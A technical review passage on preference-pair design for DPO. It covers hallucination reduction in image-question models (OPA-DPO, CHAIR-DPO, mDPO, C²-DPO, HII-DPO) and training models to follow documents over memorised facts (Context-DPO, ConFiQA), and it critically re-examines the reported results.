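Yang and colleagues worried more that corrected answers are often off-policy. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* instead calls pairs on-policy if the policy or a recent checkpoint of it wrote them. The two definitions usually agree, but under the first one a developer can make an off-policy response on-policy by training the model on it.

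This is the idea behind OPA-DPO (On-Policy Alignment DPO). The model first writes answers to questions about images. GPT-4V then compares each sentence with the image and a reference answer, scores its accuracy, and rewrites wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. SFT then makes the reference answers and the corrected answers more likely. The resulting model is both the starting point and the reference model for the last step, DPO, which uses both kinds of answer as preferred responses and the model's original answer as the rejected one. The loss also includes a term that discourages lowering the probability of the preferred responses, and an image-contrast term that compares the original image with a damaged copy.

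Unlike Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy for the squeezing effect, this SFT step leaves out the dispreferred responses, so it doesn't teach the model errors that DPO must later remove.

Yang and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open image-question model from 2023, on 4,800 examples. They tested them on AMBER, which has 1,004 images, and on 300 images from Object HalBench, also called Object-Hal. The figures are the percentages of responses that mention at least one object that isn't in the image:

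| Model | Training | AMBER | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 34.7 | 55.7 |
| | SFT step only | 23.2 | 28.0 |
| | DPO without the SFT step | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| | Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| | SFT step only | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| | DPO without the SFT step | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| | Both (OPA-DPO) | 12.8 | 16.3 |

The best earlier method on the 7B model, RLAIF-V, reached 16.2% on AMBER and 16.0% on Object HalBench with 16,000 examples. Yang and colleagues report that OPA-DPO achieved additional reductions of 13.26% and 5.39%, but these are fractions of the untrained model's rate, and the differences from RLAIF-V are 4.6 and 3.0 percentage points. Comparing OPA-DPO's 4,800 examples with RLAIF-V's 16,000 also somewhat overstates its data efficiency, because its reference answers are the preferred responses from the RLAIF-V dataset.

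SFT and DPO together clearly beat either one alone, and the same was true with half the data. It is less clear that SFT makes DPO itself work better. DPO lowered the error rate by more percentage points without prior SFT in three of the four comparisons. On AMBER with the 7B model, it lowered the rate by 12.1 points from the untrained model and by 11.6 points after SFT. But DPO removed a larger share of the remaining errors after SFT in three of the four. The strongest evidence that SFT helps DPO comes from the 13B model on AMBER, where DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points without SFT and by 8.6 points after it.

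The trained models also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 47.9% for the 7B model, although SFT alone had raised it slightly. Yang and colleagues describe the models as slightly conservative because they avoid uncertain claims and leave out some real details.

### Can DPO learn off-policy responses?

Yang and colleagues claim that a policy can never learn a preferred response whose probability under the reference model is near zero. They argue that the KL divergence goes to infinity when the policy gives a positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model. But a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the divergence stays finite, though it can be large.

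Every pair starts training with a margin of zero, however unlikely its responses are, so an off-policy pair begins with the same weight as any other. This conflicts with the claim, repeated in *P²-DPO* (2026), that the gradient vanishes because the implicit reward goes to infinity as the reference probability approaches zero.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. Suppose a short preferred response starts with a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> and beta is 0.1. Even if the preferred response accounts for the whole increase in the margin, the saturating weight falls to a fifth of its starting value by the time the response has gained 22 nats. The response's probability is then about 3.5 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, so the model would still never write it. Yang and colleagues also make this point. It explains why SFT is a sensible first step, because the SFT push on a token stays strong until that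 token becomes likely, however far the model has moved from its starting point.

The probability of a whole response is a poor guide to whether DPO can make the model likely to write it. A 100-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup>, yet the model writes answers like this all the time. The difficulty depends on how many tokens are unlikely and how unlikely they are. If a corrector changes one word to a word with a probability of one in a million, making that word likely means raising its log-probability by about 14 nats, which DPO can do. If another model rewrites the whole answer and 20 of its words each have a probability of one in a thousand, the total increase needed is nearly 140 nats. Minimal corrections are therefore much easier to learn with DPO than complete rewrites.

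The measurements are consistent with this. For 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily, Yang and colleagues found that DPO without the SFT step hardly changed the average log-probability per token, while OPA-DPO raised it significantly. Part of this difference could come from larger training steps, because the initial learning rate for SFT was twenty times the one for DPO.

Off-policy preferred responses are a handicap, but a model can benefit from the pairs without learning to write those responses. The same 7B model that had hardly learned the heavily revised answers made a third fewer errors on AMBER, perhaps because training made its own mistakes less likely. HSA-DPO, an earlier method that also uses corrected responses but has no comparable SFT step, reached 13.4% on AMBER with the 13B model, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%.

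### Ranking the model's own answers

When the model writes both responses, neither is likely to be off-policy, and the dispreferred one contains a mistake the model actually makes. But a pair is usable only if one answer is faithful and the other isn't. If the museum model gives the faithful answer, 1987, with probability 0.20, two samples form a usable pair 32% of the time, and five samples contain one 67% of the time. If that probability were 0.01, five samples would contain a usable pair less than 5% of the time. The model therefore learns little from ranked answers to questions it nearly always gets wrong. Ranking also misses any kind of error the checker can't detect.

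Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, use an object detector as the checker. Their method, CHAIR-DPO, samples two answers to a question about an image and compares the objects in each answer with those the detector finds. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i(y) = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects not found in the image}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}}$$

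and the answer with the lower score becomes the preferred one. Compagnoni and colleagues discard ties, which make up nearly 90% of the data, because a tie gives no reason to prefer either answer. This left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The pairs need no human labels and no commercial model.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Responses with a false object, AMBER (%) | Real objects mentioned, AMBER (%) |
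|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 51.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, beta 0.5 | 18.4 | 48.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO, beta 0.3 | 16.2 | 47.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO, beta 0.2 | 14.7 | 46.6 |

With a smaller beta, the model mentions fewer false objects but also fewer real ones. When Compagnoni and colleagues kept the ties at a beta of 0.2, 17.2% of responses contained a false object. Removing the ties, which made up most of the data, lowered that share, but it also lowered the share of real objects mentioned from 48.4% to 46.6%.

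The detector recognises only a fixed list of object types. If a caption calls a red bus blue or puts the bus on the wrong side of the road, the score doesn't change. If the detector misses a real cup, a caption that mentions it counts as wrong. Because the score is a fraction, it can also favour the answer with more errors. A caption with two false objects out of ten scores 0.20 and ranks above a caption with one out of four, which scores 0.25. The benchmarks mostly count the same kind of error that the training removes, so the results are little evidence of whether other kinds decreased.

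### Quality, contrast and origin

The preferred response in a pair can still contain errors, and DPO raises their probability too. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a classifier to detect whether an answer contains any hallucination. They sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions with at least one hallucinated answer and one without hallucinations. Without this filter, they had nearly twice as much data, but the share of responses with a false object on Object HalBench was 19.0% instead of 13.7%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 65% instead of 34%, higher than the untrained model's 61%, although that benchmark has only 96 questions.

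The studies also agree that the two responses should be similar in form but differ clearly in whether the context supports them. Heavy rewriting hurt results in *TrueBrief*, text that didn't look like a clarifying question hurt them in the experiments of Kebir and colleagues, and too much noise made the pairs of Duong and colleagues useless. *HII-DPO* (2026) uses the most similar pairs, which are the model's own descriptions and are identical until one sentence, where one continues accurately and the other mentions an object that a detector can't find in the image. Pairs can also be too similar. Duong and colleagues' low-noise pairs caused likelihood displacement, and ties in CHAIR-DPO added only random labels.

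Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the origin of the responses matters. They kept the same dispreferred responses, all written by the model, and replaced the preferred ones with reference answers from the datasets. After training on these off-policy pairs, 24.3% of responses on Object HalBench had a false object, compared with 13.7% when the model had written both responses in each pair. The rate before this round of training was 48.7%, so the off-policy pairs still halved it. The reference answers may also differ from the model's answers in length and style, and the model could learn those differences instead of faithfulness.

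*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) finds that the kind of pairs a model needs changes during training, so on-policy pairs aren't the best choice at every stage. Some developers begin with off-policy pairs as a warm-up. Yu and colleagues, for example, used one round of reference answers before the round of sampled ones. Fully online training also needs a judge throughout, which is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a cheaper compromise, in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with an existing dataset.

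For the museum model, a developer could sample several answers with the page in the input and, if both years occur, pair a 1987 answer as preferred with a 1985 answer as rejected. If no sample gives 1987, a corrector could change only the year in a sampled answer. A short round of SFT on the corrected answer could then make the model likely enough to produce it for DPO to use.

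## Can DPO make a model follow a document over its own memory?

Before training, the museum model outputs the year in its memory more often than the year on the page. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to such conflicts between a model's memory and a document. The paper appeared in the Findings of the ACL in 2025, and later researchers often use its method as a baseline.

### Documents with altered facts

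To train and test for such conflicts, Bi and colleagues built the ConFiQA benchmark. They began with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). Their 30,295 triples are about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, so a model has probably memorised these facts.

Bi and colleagues link triples to make questions with several steps. Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III, so one question is who heads the state where Moore is a citizen. To create a conflict, they replace the last item of each triple with another of the same kind. Moore becomes a citizen of the United States, and the head of state of the United States becomes Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. GPT-4 writes a description of about 100 words for each subject from the true facts, and a program then swaps the names,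 including aliases and related word forms. They don't give GPT-4 the false facts, because it might ignore or contradict them.

In the finished document, Moore helped the American team win the 1966 World Cup but still played for West Ham. Some swaps fail outright. One document moves the Hindi film *Gully Boy* from India to the United States, and a sentence in it begins "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because the program mistook "in" for India's country code.

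ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions. One set has single-step questions that each depend on one altered fact. The other two use chains of two to four facts, with one fact per chain altered in one set and every fact altered in the other.

Each question also yields a preference pair. The input is the altered document and the question. The preferred response states the altered chain, in which Moore is a citizen of the United States, whose head of state is Komšić. The dispreferred response, which Bi and colleagues call "stubborn", uses the same sentence templates for the true chain and ends with Charles III. Nobody has to judge the responses, and they match in form. The stubborn response also contains what the model probably remembers, unlike an inserted error such as 1870. However, the wording of the templates may make both responses off-policy.

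### What changed after training

*P*<sub>c</sub> is the percentage of answers that give the document's answer without denying it or also giving the true one. *P*<sub>o</sub> is the percentage that contain the original, true answer. *M*<sub>R</sub> is the share of memory among the answers that take a side:

$$M_R = \frac{P_o}{P_c + P_o}$$

On single-step questions, Llama-3-8B has a *P*<sub>c</sub> of 35.8% and a *P*<sub>o</sub> of 44.3% before DPO, which gives an *M*<sub>R</sub> of 55.3%. After DPO, its *M*<sub>R</sub> falls to 15.4%.

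Bi and colleagues compared DPO with prompting and with SFT on the faithful responses. Their stronger prompt presents the document as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with passages altered to support a different answer. The Natural Questions results use *P*<sub>s</sub>, an older, looser measure that also counts answers mentioning both the altered fact and the true one.

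| Model | Method | Single step, *P*<sub>c</sub> | Chain, one fact altered, *P*<sub>c</sub> | Chain, all facts altered, *P*<sub>c</sub> | Natural Questions, *P*<sub>s</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 35.8 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 60.7 |
| | "Bob" prompt | 32.7 | 24.0 | 13.0 | 87.4 |
| | SFT | 36.9 | 32.7 | 23.5 | 61.8 |
| | DPO | 69.7 | 54.6 | 48.9 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 24.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 54.8 |
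| | "Bob" prompt | 58.0 | 43.3 | 31.0 | 87.0 |
| | SFT | 24.8 | 21.9 | 11.5 | 55.7 |
| | DPO | 74.3 | 61.2 | 54.9 | 92.5 |

DPO had the best score in every column, though changing only the prompt produced about two thirds of DPO's single-step gain on Qwen2 and most of its gain on Natural Questions. Natural Questions is the better test of whether the training generalises, because the ConFiQA scores may include questions the models had trained on. The paper describes no split of ConFiQA into training and test questions, and *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 18,000 training examples for Context-DPO, which is the size of the whole benchmark.

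The paper's headline figure is a 280% improvement for Qwen2-7B. Bi and colleagues got it by averaging the relative gains in *P*<sub>c</sub> on the three ConFiQA sets, which were 210%, 182% and 449%. The last gain is so large because the model started at 10% on that set. Its average *P*<sub>c</sub> rose by 45 percentage points, from 18.6% to 63.5%. For Llama-3-8B, the same calculation gives about 100%, but the paper reports 78%, which is close to the gain on one of the three sets.

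*P*<sub>c</sub> is also a strict measure. Asked who wrote *The Silmarillion*, with a document that credits Hikaru Nakamura, untrained Llama-3-8B answered that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote it, "not Hikaru Nakamura". That counts as a failure under *P*<sub>c</sub>, though many users would welcome the correction. *REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as correct if it contained the document's answer anywhere. By this measure, untrained Llama-3-8B scored 81.9% on the single-step questions and Context-DPO scored 89.6%. The prompts in *REFO* may also have differed, but part of the gain in *P*<sub>c</sub> probably comes from models that stopped correcting the document. On chains with every fact altered, the looser score still rose from 33.7% to 71.7%, so DPO also changed which answer the models reached.

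### Why did SFT hardly help?

SFT on the same faithful responses raised Qwen2's single-step *P*<sub>c</sub> by only 0.8 points. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to generalise the goal of following the context, and that comparing two responses conveys this goal better. But their appendix describes only the format of the SFT data. It omits the learning rate, number of epochs and number of examples used for SFT, so readers can't tell whether the comparison was fair.

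Such a small change is suspicious. Every faithful response in ConFiQA gives the document's answer, so a model that had learned these responses should have scored far above 24.8%, at least on questions like the ones it was trained on. Most likely, the SFT run was too short or its steps were too small.

DPO may still have an advantage with these pairs. SFT teaches the model the stiff wording of the templates along with the answer. In DPO, the loss terms for the shared opening, "Bobby Moore is a citizen of United", cancel, so training acts on the choice between "States" and "Kingdom".

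Later comparisons found a much smaller gap between SFT and Context-DPO. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train Llama-3-8B on 10,000 synthetic questions, some of them with altered documents. The model then gave exactly the document's answer on 65.1% of ConFiQA questions, up from 49.2%, compared with 66.3% for Context-DPO. The SFT data were different, so this doesn't repeat the original comparison, but SFT can clearly raise a model's score on this benchmark.

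Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with SFT and DPO. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without a document, so there was a memory to override. The update rate is the share of answers that match the document, among those that match either the document or the model's memory. On CounterFact, a set of short false statements, SFT on conflicts raised the rate by 6.3 points and DPO by 9.2, averaged over four runs each. DPO trained on 4,500 pairs for three epochs and SFT on 1,500 examples for two, so even this gap may partly reflect the amount of training. DPO is probably better than SFT for these conflicts, but by much less than the original table suggests.

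### What changes inside the model

Bi and colleagues also looked at the token where the two answers first differ. If the document supports "United States" and memory supports "United Kingdom", the word "United" fits both, so their procedure skips it and records the model's score for the next token. They did this for 2,000 questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark in which the prompt states a changed fact. The average score of the document's token rose by 16.8 to 21.0 points, depending on the model, and that token ranked first more often. This shows where the change appears but doesn't explain it, because a model that gives the document's answer more often must assign its tokens more probability.

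Before DPO training, Gupta and Gupta averaged Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden vectors over questions where it followed the document and over questions where it followed its memory, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference while the pre-DPO model answered raised its share of document answers from 46.7% to 56.9%. The DPO model reached 75.9% on the same 137 questions without the addition. Subtracting the difference from the DPO model's hidden vectors lowered its share to 42.5%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to 70.1%. Subtracting the difference also made the model more likely to give neither answer, so part of the drop may be general damage to the model.

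DPO therefore seems to work at least partly by strengthening the model's existing tendency to use the document. That may be why it works so quickly. In one run, the update rate on ConFiQA rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first fifth of training, then only to 96.1% by the end.

### Questions without a conflict

A model that learns to prefer documents might lose some of its own knowledge. To check this, Bi and colleagues tested four models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, without giving them any documents. They report that scores changed by no more than 1% on average. That is true when the four models are averaged together, but Llama-2-7B lost 1.3 points and Mistral-7B lost 1.5, averaged over the test's three scores. The largest drop on any one score was 2.2 points. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2 changed by less than a point on every score. The loss of knowledge is small,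 but a test without documents doesn't measure what a model does when a document is misleading.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the original evaluation hardly covered ordinary retrieval, in which a search supplies passages that are mostly true and often irrelevant. Si and colleagues tested Context-DPO on four question sets with retrieved passages, and average accuracy fell slightly, from 44.8% to 43.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 45.3% to 43.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues found a small gain on SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that answers it. Gupta and Gupta found that DPO on ConFiQA left Qwen2.5-1.5B's score almost unchanged on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several passages, but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 3 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 9.5. Training on conflicts seems to help little with ordinary reading and can make it worse.

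### When the document is wrong

In every ConFiQA conflict, the document is false and the training rewards the model for following it. A model could learn from this that the supplied text is right whenever it disagrees with the model's memory. It would then repeat a deliberate falsehood as readily as the guidebook's misprint.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, found that even models without such training relied too heavily on false documents. Besides synthetic errors, they tested Reddit posts containing real people's factual mistakes. Their alternative goal is situated faithfulness, which means answering correctly whether or not the document is right. They score it as

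$$\mathrm{SF} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_t + \mathrm{Acc}_f}{2}$$

where Acc<sub>t</sub> is the accuracy with true documents and Acc<sub>f</sub> the accuracy with false ones.

A model that always follows the document scores 50%, however much it knows. If it could answer 70% of the questions correctly from memory, it would score 70% by ignoring every document and 85% by always choosing the right source. Context-DPO trains a model to follow the document, so by this measure a model that learned to do so perfectly would score lower than if it ignored every document.

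But the score gives true and false documents equal weight. If only 2% of documents are false, always following them gives 98% accuracy, and perfect judgement would raise that only to 99.4%. Many tasks also require the model to follow the document, as with the lawyer's contract. A company that has just changed its refund policy wants the new policy in the answer.

A model's memory also goes out of date. The Bobby Moore example lists Joe Biden as US head of state among its true facts, which stopped being true in January 2025, a month after the paper appeared. A document naming his successor contradicts the memory of a model trained in 2024, just as an altered document does, but following the newer document gives the right answer. The objection is therefore strongest when documents come from open or hostile sources and the user wants the truth rather than a report of the text.

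DPO can also train a model for that second goal. Huang and colleagues' method, CR-DPO, uses pairs of written arguments about which source to trust. When the model's own answer is wrong, it receives a correct document, and the preferred argument is for trusting the document. When its own answer is right, it receives a false document, and the preferred argument is for trusting its memory. To obtain the dispreferred argument, they tell the model that the wrong source is correct and ask it to justify that. Because the training data includes both cases, the model can't satisfy all the pairs by always trusting the same source. CR-DPO improved Llama-3-8B by 8.9% on average, including on datasets outside its training.

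### Newer models and later methods

Bi and colleagues found that newer and larger models tended to follow documents less. On single-step questions, *P*<sub>c</sub> was 61.5% for Llama-2-7B, 35.8% for Llama-3-8B and 12.1% for GPT-4o. Later results don't show a steady decline. Si and colleagues tested leading models of early 2025 on ConFiQA, and DeepSeek R1 gave exactly the document's answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4o and 26.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

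The quality of the documents may explain part of the variation. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. Models answered from memory 47% of the time when the documents were made by simply swapping names, but in the other experiment they followed fluent false documents 96% of the time. ConFiQA relies on swapped names, which can make a document implausible, such as one that puts Mumbai in an American film. Its scores may therefore overstate how often models answer from memory when the text is well written.

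Conflicts between a document and a model's memory still cause errors in more recent models. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored about 31 points lower on tasks that depend on the document when the document implausibly contradicted its memory. The model also made the opposite error. On questions it should have answered from memory, a plausible false passage lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, according to results cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Training a model to follow documents more often would address the first problem but probably worsen the second.

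In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 39 open models each question twice, once with a document that answers it and once with a document that doesn't. Most models too often answered both times. With unaltered facts, Gemma 4 31B chose correctly when to answer in 75.7% of these pairs and also gave the right answer in 70.7%. With altered facts, the figures were 69.7% and 34.8%, so in about a third of the pairs it was right to try to answer but didn't give the document's answer.

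Several later training methods keep the DPO loss but change the preference pairs. Wang and colleagues' method, REFO, first trains the model to prefer its own answers written with the document over those written without it. It then compares answers from successive versions of the model, using a separate faithfulness scorer to select the pairs. REFO trained on ordinary search queries rather than ConFiQA, but with Llama-3-8B it scored 93.4% on ConFiQA's single-step questions, against 89.6% for Context-DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, Context-DPO remained slightly ahead of the basic version of REFO on both sets of multi-step questions.

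Long and colleagues' method, CopyPasteLLM, trains a model to prefer answers that copy passages from the document. It needs only 365 questions with documents, each yielding about five preference pairs. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with altered science passages, it reached 92.8% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 80.2% for Context-DPO. However, 241 of its training questions came from FaithEval, and Long and colleagues removed these from the test. On ConFiQA's single-step questions, Context-DPO led by 88.9% to 83.6%, but it had the advantage of familiar data. Long and colleagues warn that a model trained to copy may also reproduce a source's errors.

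Studies disagree on whether Context-DPO helps on FaithEval. Si and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 52.0% to 37.5%, while Gupta and Gupta found that DPO on ConFiQA pairs raised the scores of all three models they tested on FaithEval by 3 to 5 points. Differences in the prompts and in how the chosen option was extracted could explain the conflicting results. On ConFiQA itself, Gupta and Gupta's five DPO models reached update rates of 94% to 98%, so the effect is far larger on questions that resemble the training data.

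DPO is still a sensible choice for a small open model that must follow the document, though the original Context-DPO pairs are no longer the best option. DPO may or may not work better than reinforcement learning. Si and colleagues' specialised form of reinforcement learning beat Context-DPO, but the standard forms that Gupta and Gupta tried barely helped. The models trained in these comparisons had at most 14 billion parameters. For a more capable model, instructions may be enough if the aim is to decide whether to trust the document rather than always follow it. Huang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 24.2 points without training, by telling it that the document might be wrong and having it weigh the document against its own knowledge.

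## Does the trained model respond to the context or only to the wording of answers?

A DPO pair has one context and two responses. The model can lower the loss by learning any difference between the preferred and dispreferred responses, even one unrelated to the context.

Suppose a developer collects pairs about a thousand museums, and every preferred response has a cautious opening. In a typical pair, the preferred response is "The page suggests that it opened in 1987." and the rejected one is "It opened in 1985." The margin depends on both the opening and the year. If training raises the log-odds of the cautious opening by 22 nats without changing the relative odds of the years, the margin at a beta of 0.1 is 2.2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.105. The model still gives 1985 two and a half times as often as 1987, but now it writes "The page suggests that it opened in 1985," which attributes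 a year from the model's own memory to the page.

This shortcut is easy to learn because the opening is the same in all thousand pairs, while the years differ. Once the model has learned it, each pair carries little weight in training, so further training does little to correct the years.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested for this problem in models that answer questions about images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench, so it could apparently learn as much from the text alone. But ordinary DPO had raised the score on this small benchmark only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that could have come from the images.

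### Keeping the response and changing the context

The mDPO method adds comparisons in which the question and the response stay the same and only the image differs. If *q* is the question, *c* the true context and *c'* an altered one, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid c, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c', q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid c', q)}\right)$$

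For the museum, *c* could be the guidebook page and *c'* a copy with the year deleted. The response "The page suggests that it opened in 1987." appears on both sides of the comparison, so making its cautious opening more likely by the same factor with both pages doesn't change the loss. The loss falls only if the choice of page affects the response's probability more than it did before training.

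The model could achieve this just by making the response less likely with the altered page. mDPO therefore keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds an anchor, −log σ(*r̂*(*c*, *q*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − δ), where δ is zero by default. The anchor keeps the preferred response from becoming less likely by pushing its implicit reward above zero.

The original derivation of DPO doesn't cover the context term. There, the partition function cancels because both responses have the same input. With two contexts, the difference between the true rewards is

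$$r(c,q,y) - r(c',q,y) = \hat r(c,q,y) - \hat r(c',q,y) + \beta \log \frac{Z(c,q)}{Z(c',q)}$$

where *r̂* is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. In the earlier museum example with beta at 1, only the answer 1987 had a reward, ln 9, and *Z* was 2.6. Suppose that deleting the year moves this reward to "The document does not say", which the reference model still gives a probability of 0.10. *Z* is then 1.8. The true reward of 1987 differs by 2.20 between the two pages, but its implicit reward differs by only 1.83. The missing 0.37 is the logarithm of 2.6/1.8.

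In the original theory, rewards are interchangeable if they differ only by a constant for each input, but that constant affects comparisons between contexts. The mDPO term is therefore exact only if preferences between contexts match the one version of the reward for which *Z* equals one for every input, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

Wang and colleagues include the partition function when they introduce the DPO reward, then omit it from the context term without comment. They argue intuitively that if only the image differs, the model has to use the image to satisfy the label. The rest of their case is experimental. One could also defend the term without reference to RLHF, because it directly rewards the model for letting the context affect the probability of the answer.

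The table shows the percentages of responses with hallucinated content on two image-description benchmarks, and how many of the real objects the models mentioned:

| Model | Training | Object HalBench | AMBER | Real objects mentioned, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| | DPO | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| | mDPO | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
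| | DPO | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| | mDPO | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Removing the context term did more harm than removing the anchor. Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 40.3% without the context term, and to 34.3% without the anchor. Of the altered images tested, a random crop of up to 20% of the original worked best. An unrelated image gave a rate of 40.7%, no better on this benchmark than omitting the term, probably because a model can spot an unrelated image without looking at details. mDPO helped most with questions that make a false assumption about the image. Bunny scored 4.17 out of 6 on these, compared with 1.50 after DPO, though MMHal-Bench has only about a dozen such questions.

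### Measuring what the context adds

Instead of comparing one response across two contexts, one can compare the whole margin. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, use inputs that contain an image, a question and a correct caption describing the image. If *x* is the full input, *x'* is the input without the caption and *m* is the DPO margin, their contextual preference gain is

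$$\mathrm{CPG}(x, x') = m(x) - m(x')$$

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two of its variants, then measured the gain on 2,000 of the training examples. Most gains were close to zero for all three methods. Across several models, higher gains were associated with fewer hallucinations. Ko and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves models unresponsive to context, and they point out that the DPO loss can approach zero even if the context contributes nothing to the preference.

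Implicit rewards measure change since the start of training, so a gain of zero means that training didn't increase the effect of the caption on the preference. Suppose the odds of 1987 against 1985 start at 0.4 with the guidebook page and 0.05 without it. If training multiplies both by ten, they become 4 and 0.5. The gain is zero, but the odds are still eight times higher with the page than without it, so "blind" is too strong a word for this result. In the experiment, the image also stayed in the input, so the caption was less necessary if the model could identify the objects from the image.

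Their method, C²-DPO, trains on the gain directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) - \lambda_c \log \sigma\big(\mathrm{CPG}(x,x')\big) + \lambda_u\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x')$$

where λ<sub>c</sub> and λ<sub>u</sub> are weights, which Ko and colleagues set to 0.3 or 0.5. A cautious opening that becomes equally more likely with and without the context adds the same amount to both margins, so it can't increase the gain. The partition functions also cancel within each margin, so C²-DPO avoids the leftover term in mDPO, although the derivation of DPO doesn't lead to this loss either.

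The last term prevents the model from increasing the gain by reversing its preference when the caption is missing. The term makes sense if the image still supports the preferred response. It would be harmful for the museum page because it would train the model to answer 1987 when nothing in its input gives that year.

All the trained models in the next table used preference pairs from SENTINEL, an earlier DPO dataset. The figures are again percentages of responses with hallucinated content:

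| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1.6 | 16.1 |

Adding captions to ordinary DPO reduced hallucinations far more than switching from DPO to C²-DPO did, so ordinary DPO evidently benefits from the captions in some way. Ko and colleagues emphasise a 36% reduction for Qwen2-VL-2B on Object HalBench, a drop from 2.5% to 1.6%, or about three responses in 300. They also report a 60% reduction in the share of mentioned objects that are false, but their figures show a drop from 1.6% to 1.0%, which is 37.5%.

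If a low gain caused the hallucinations, adding only the gain term to DPO should have reduced them, but it left LLaVA's rate on Object HalBench at 5.9% and raised Qwen's from 2.5% to 3.5%. The rates fell only when the last term was also present. C²-DPO had a larger advantage over DPO when the captions were unreliable. With half of the caption text masked at random during training, Qwen's rate was 8.4% with C²-DPO and 13.0% with DPO. But when *x'* lacked the image instead of the caption, the AMBER rate was 18.2%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO with captions. These results support C²-DPO more strongly than they support the claim that a low gain causes hallucinations.

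### Images that contradict the usual guess

Another approach keeps the ordinary DPO loss but chooses contexts in which guessing fails. *HII-DPO* describes how to make such contexts from photographs. An object detector finds, say, the sink in a photograph of a kitchen, and a program masks it until the detector no longer recognises it. The model then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention a sink, the image goes into the training set. Both responses in each pair describe the masked image, but only the preferred one is accurate.

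A model that associates every kitchen with a sink would favour the dispreferred response. It can lower the loss by using the image, but it can also take a shortcut and never mention sinks in kitchens. Training on some unmasked kitchen images, with the sink in the preferred response, would remove this shortcut.

*HII-DPO* also introduces a test of about 800 masked images that had misled several models. The figures are percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

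| Training | Says the missing object is visible when asked | Mentions it in a description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| mDPO | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| SENTINEL | 38.3 | 38.8 |
| HII-DPO | 28.1 | 18.8 |
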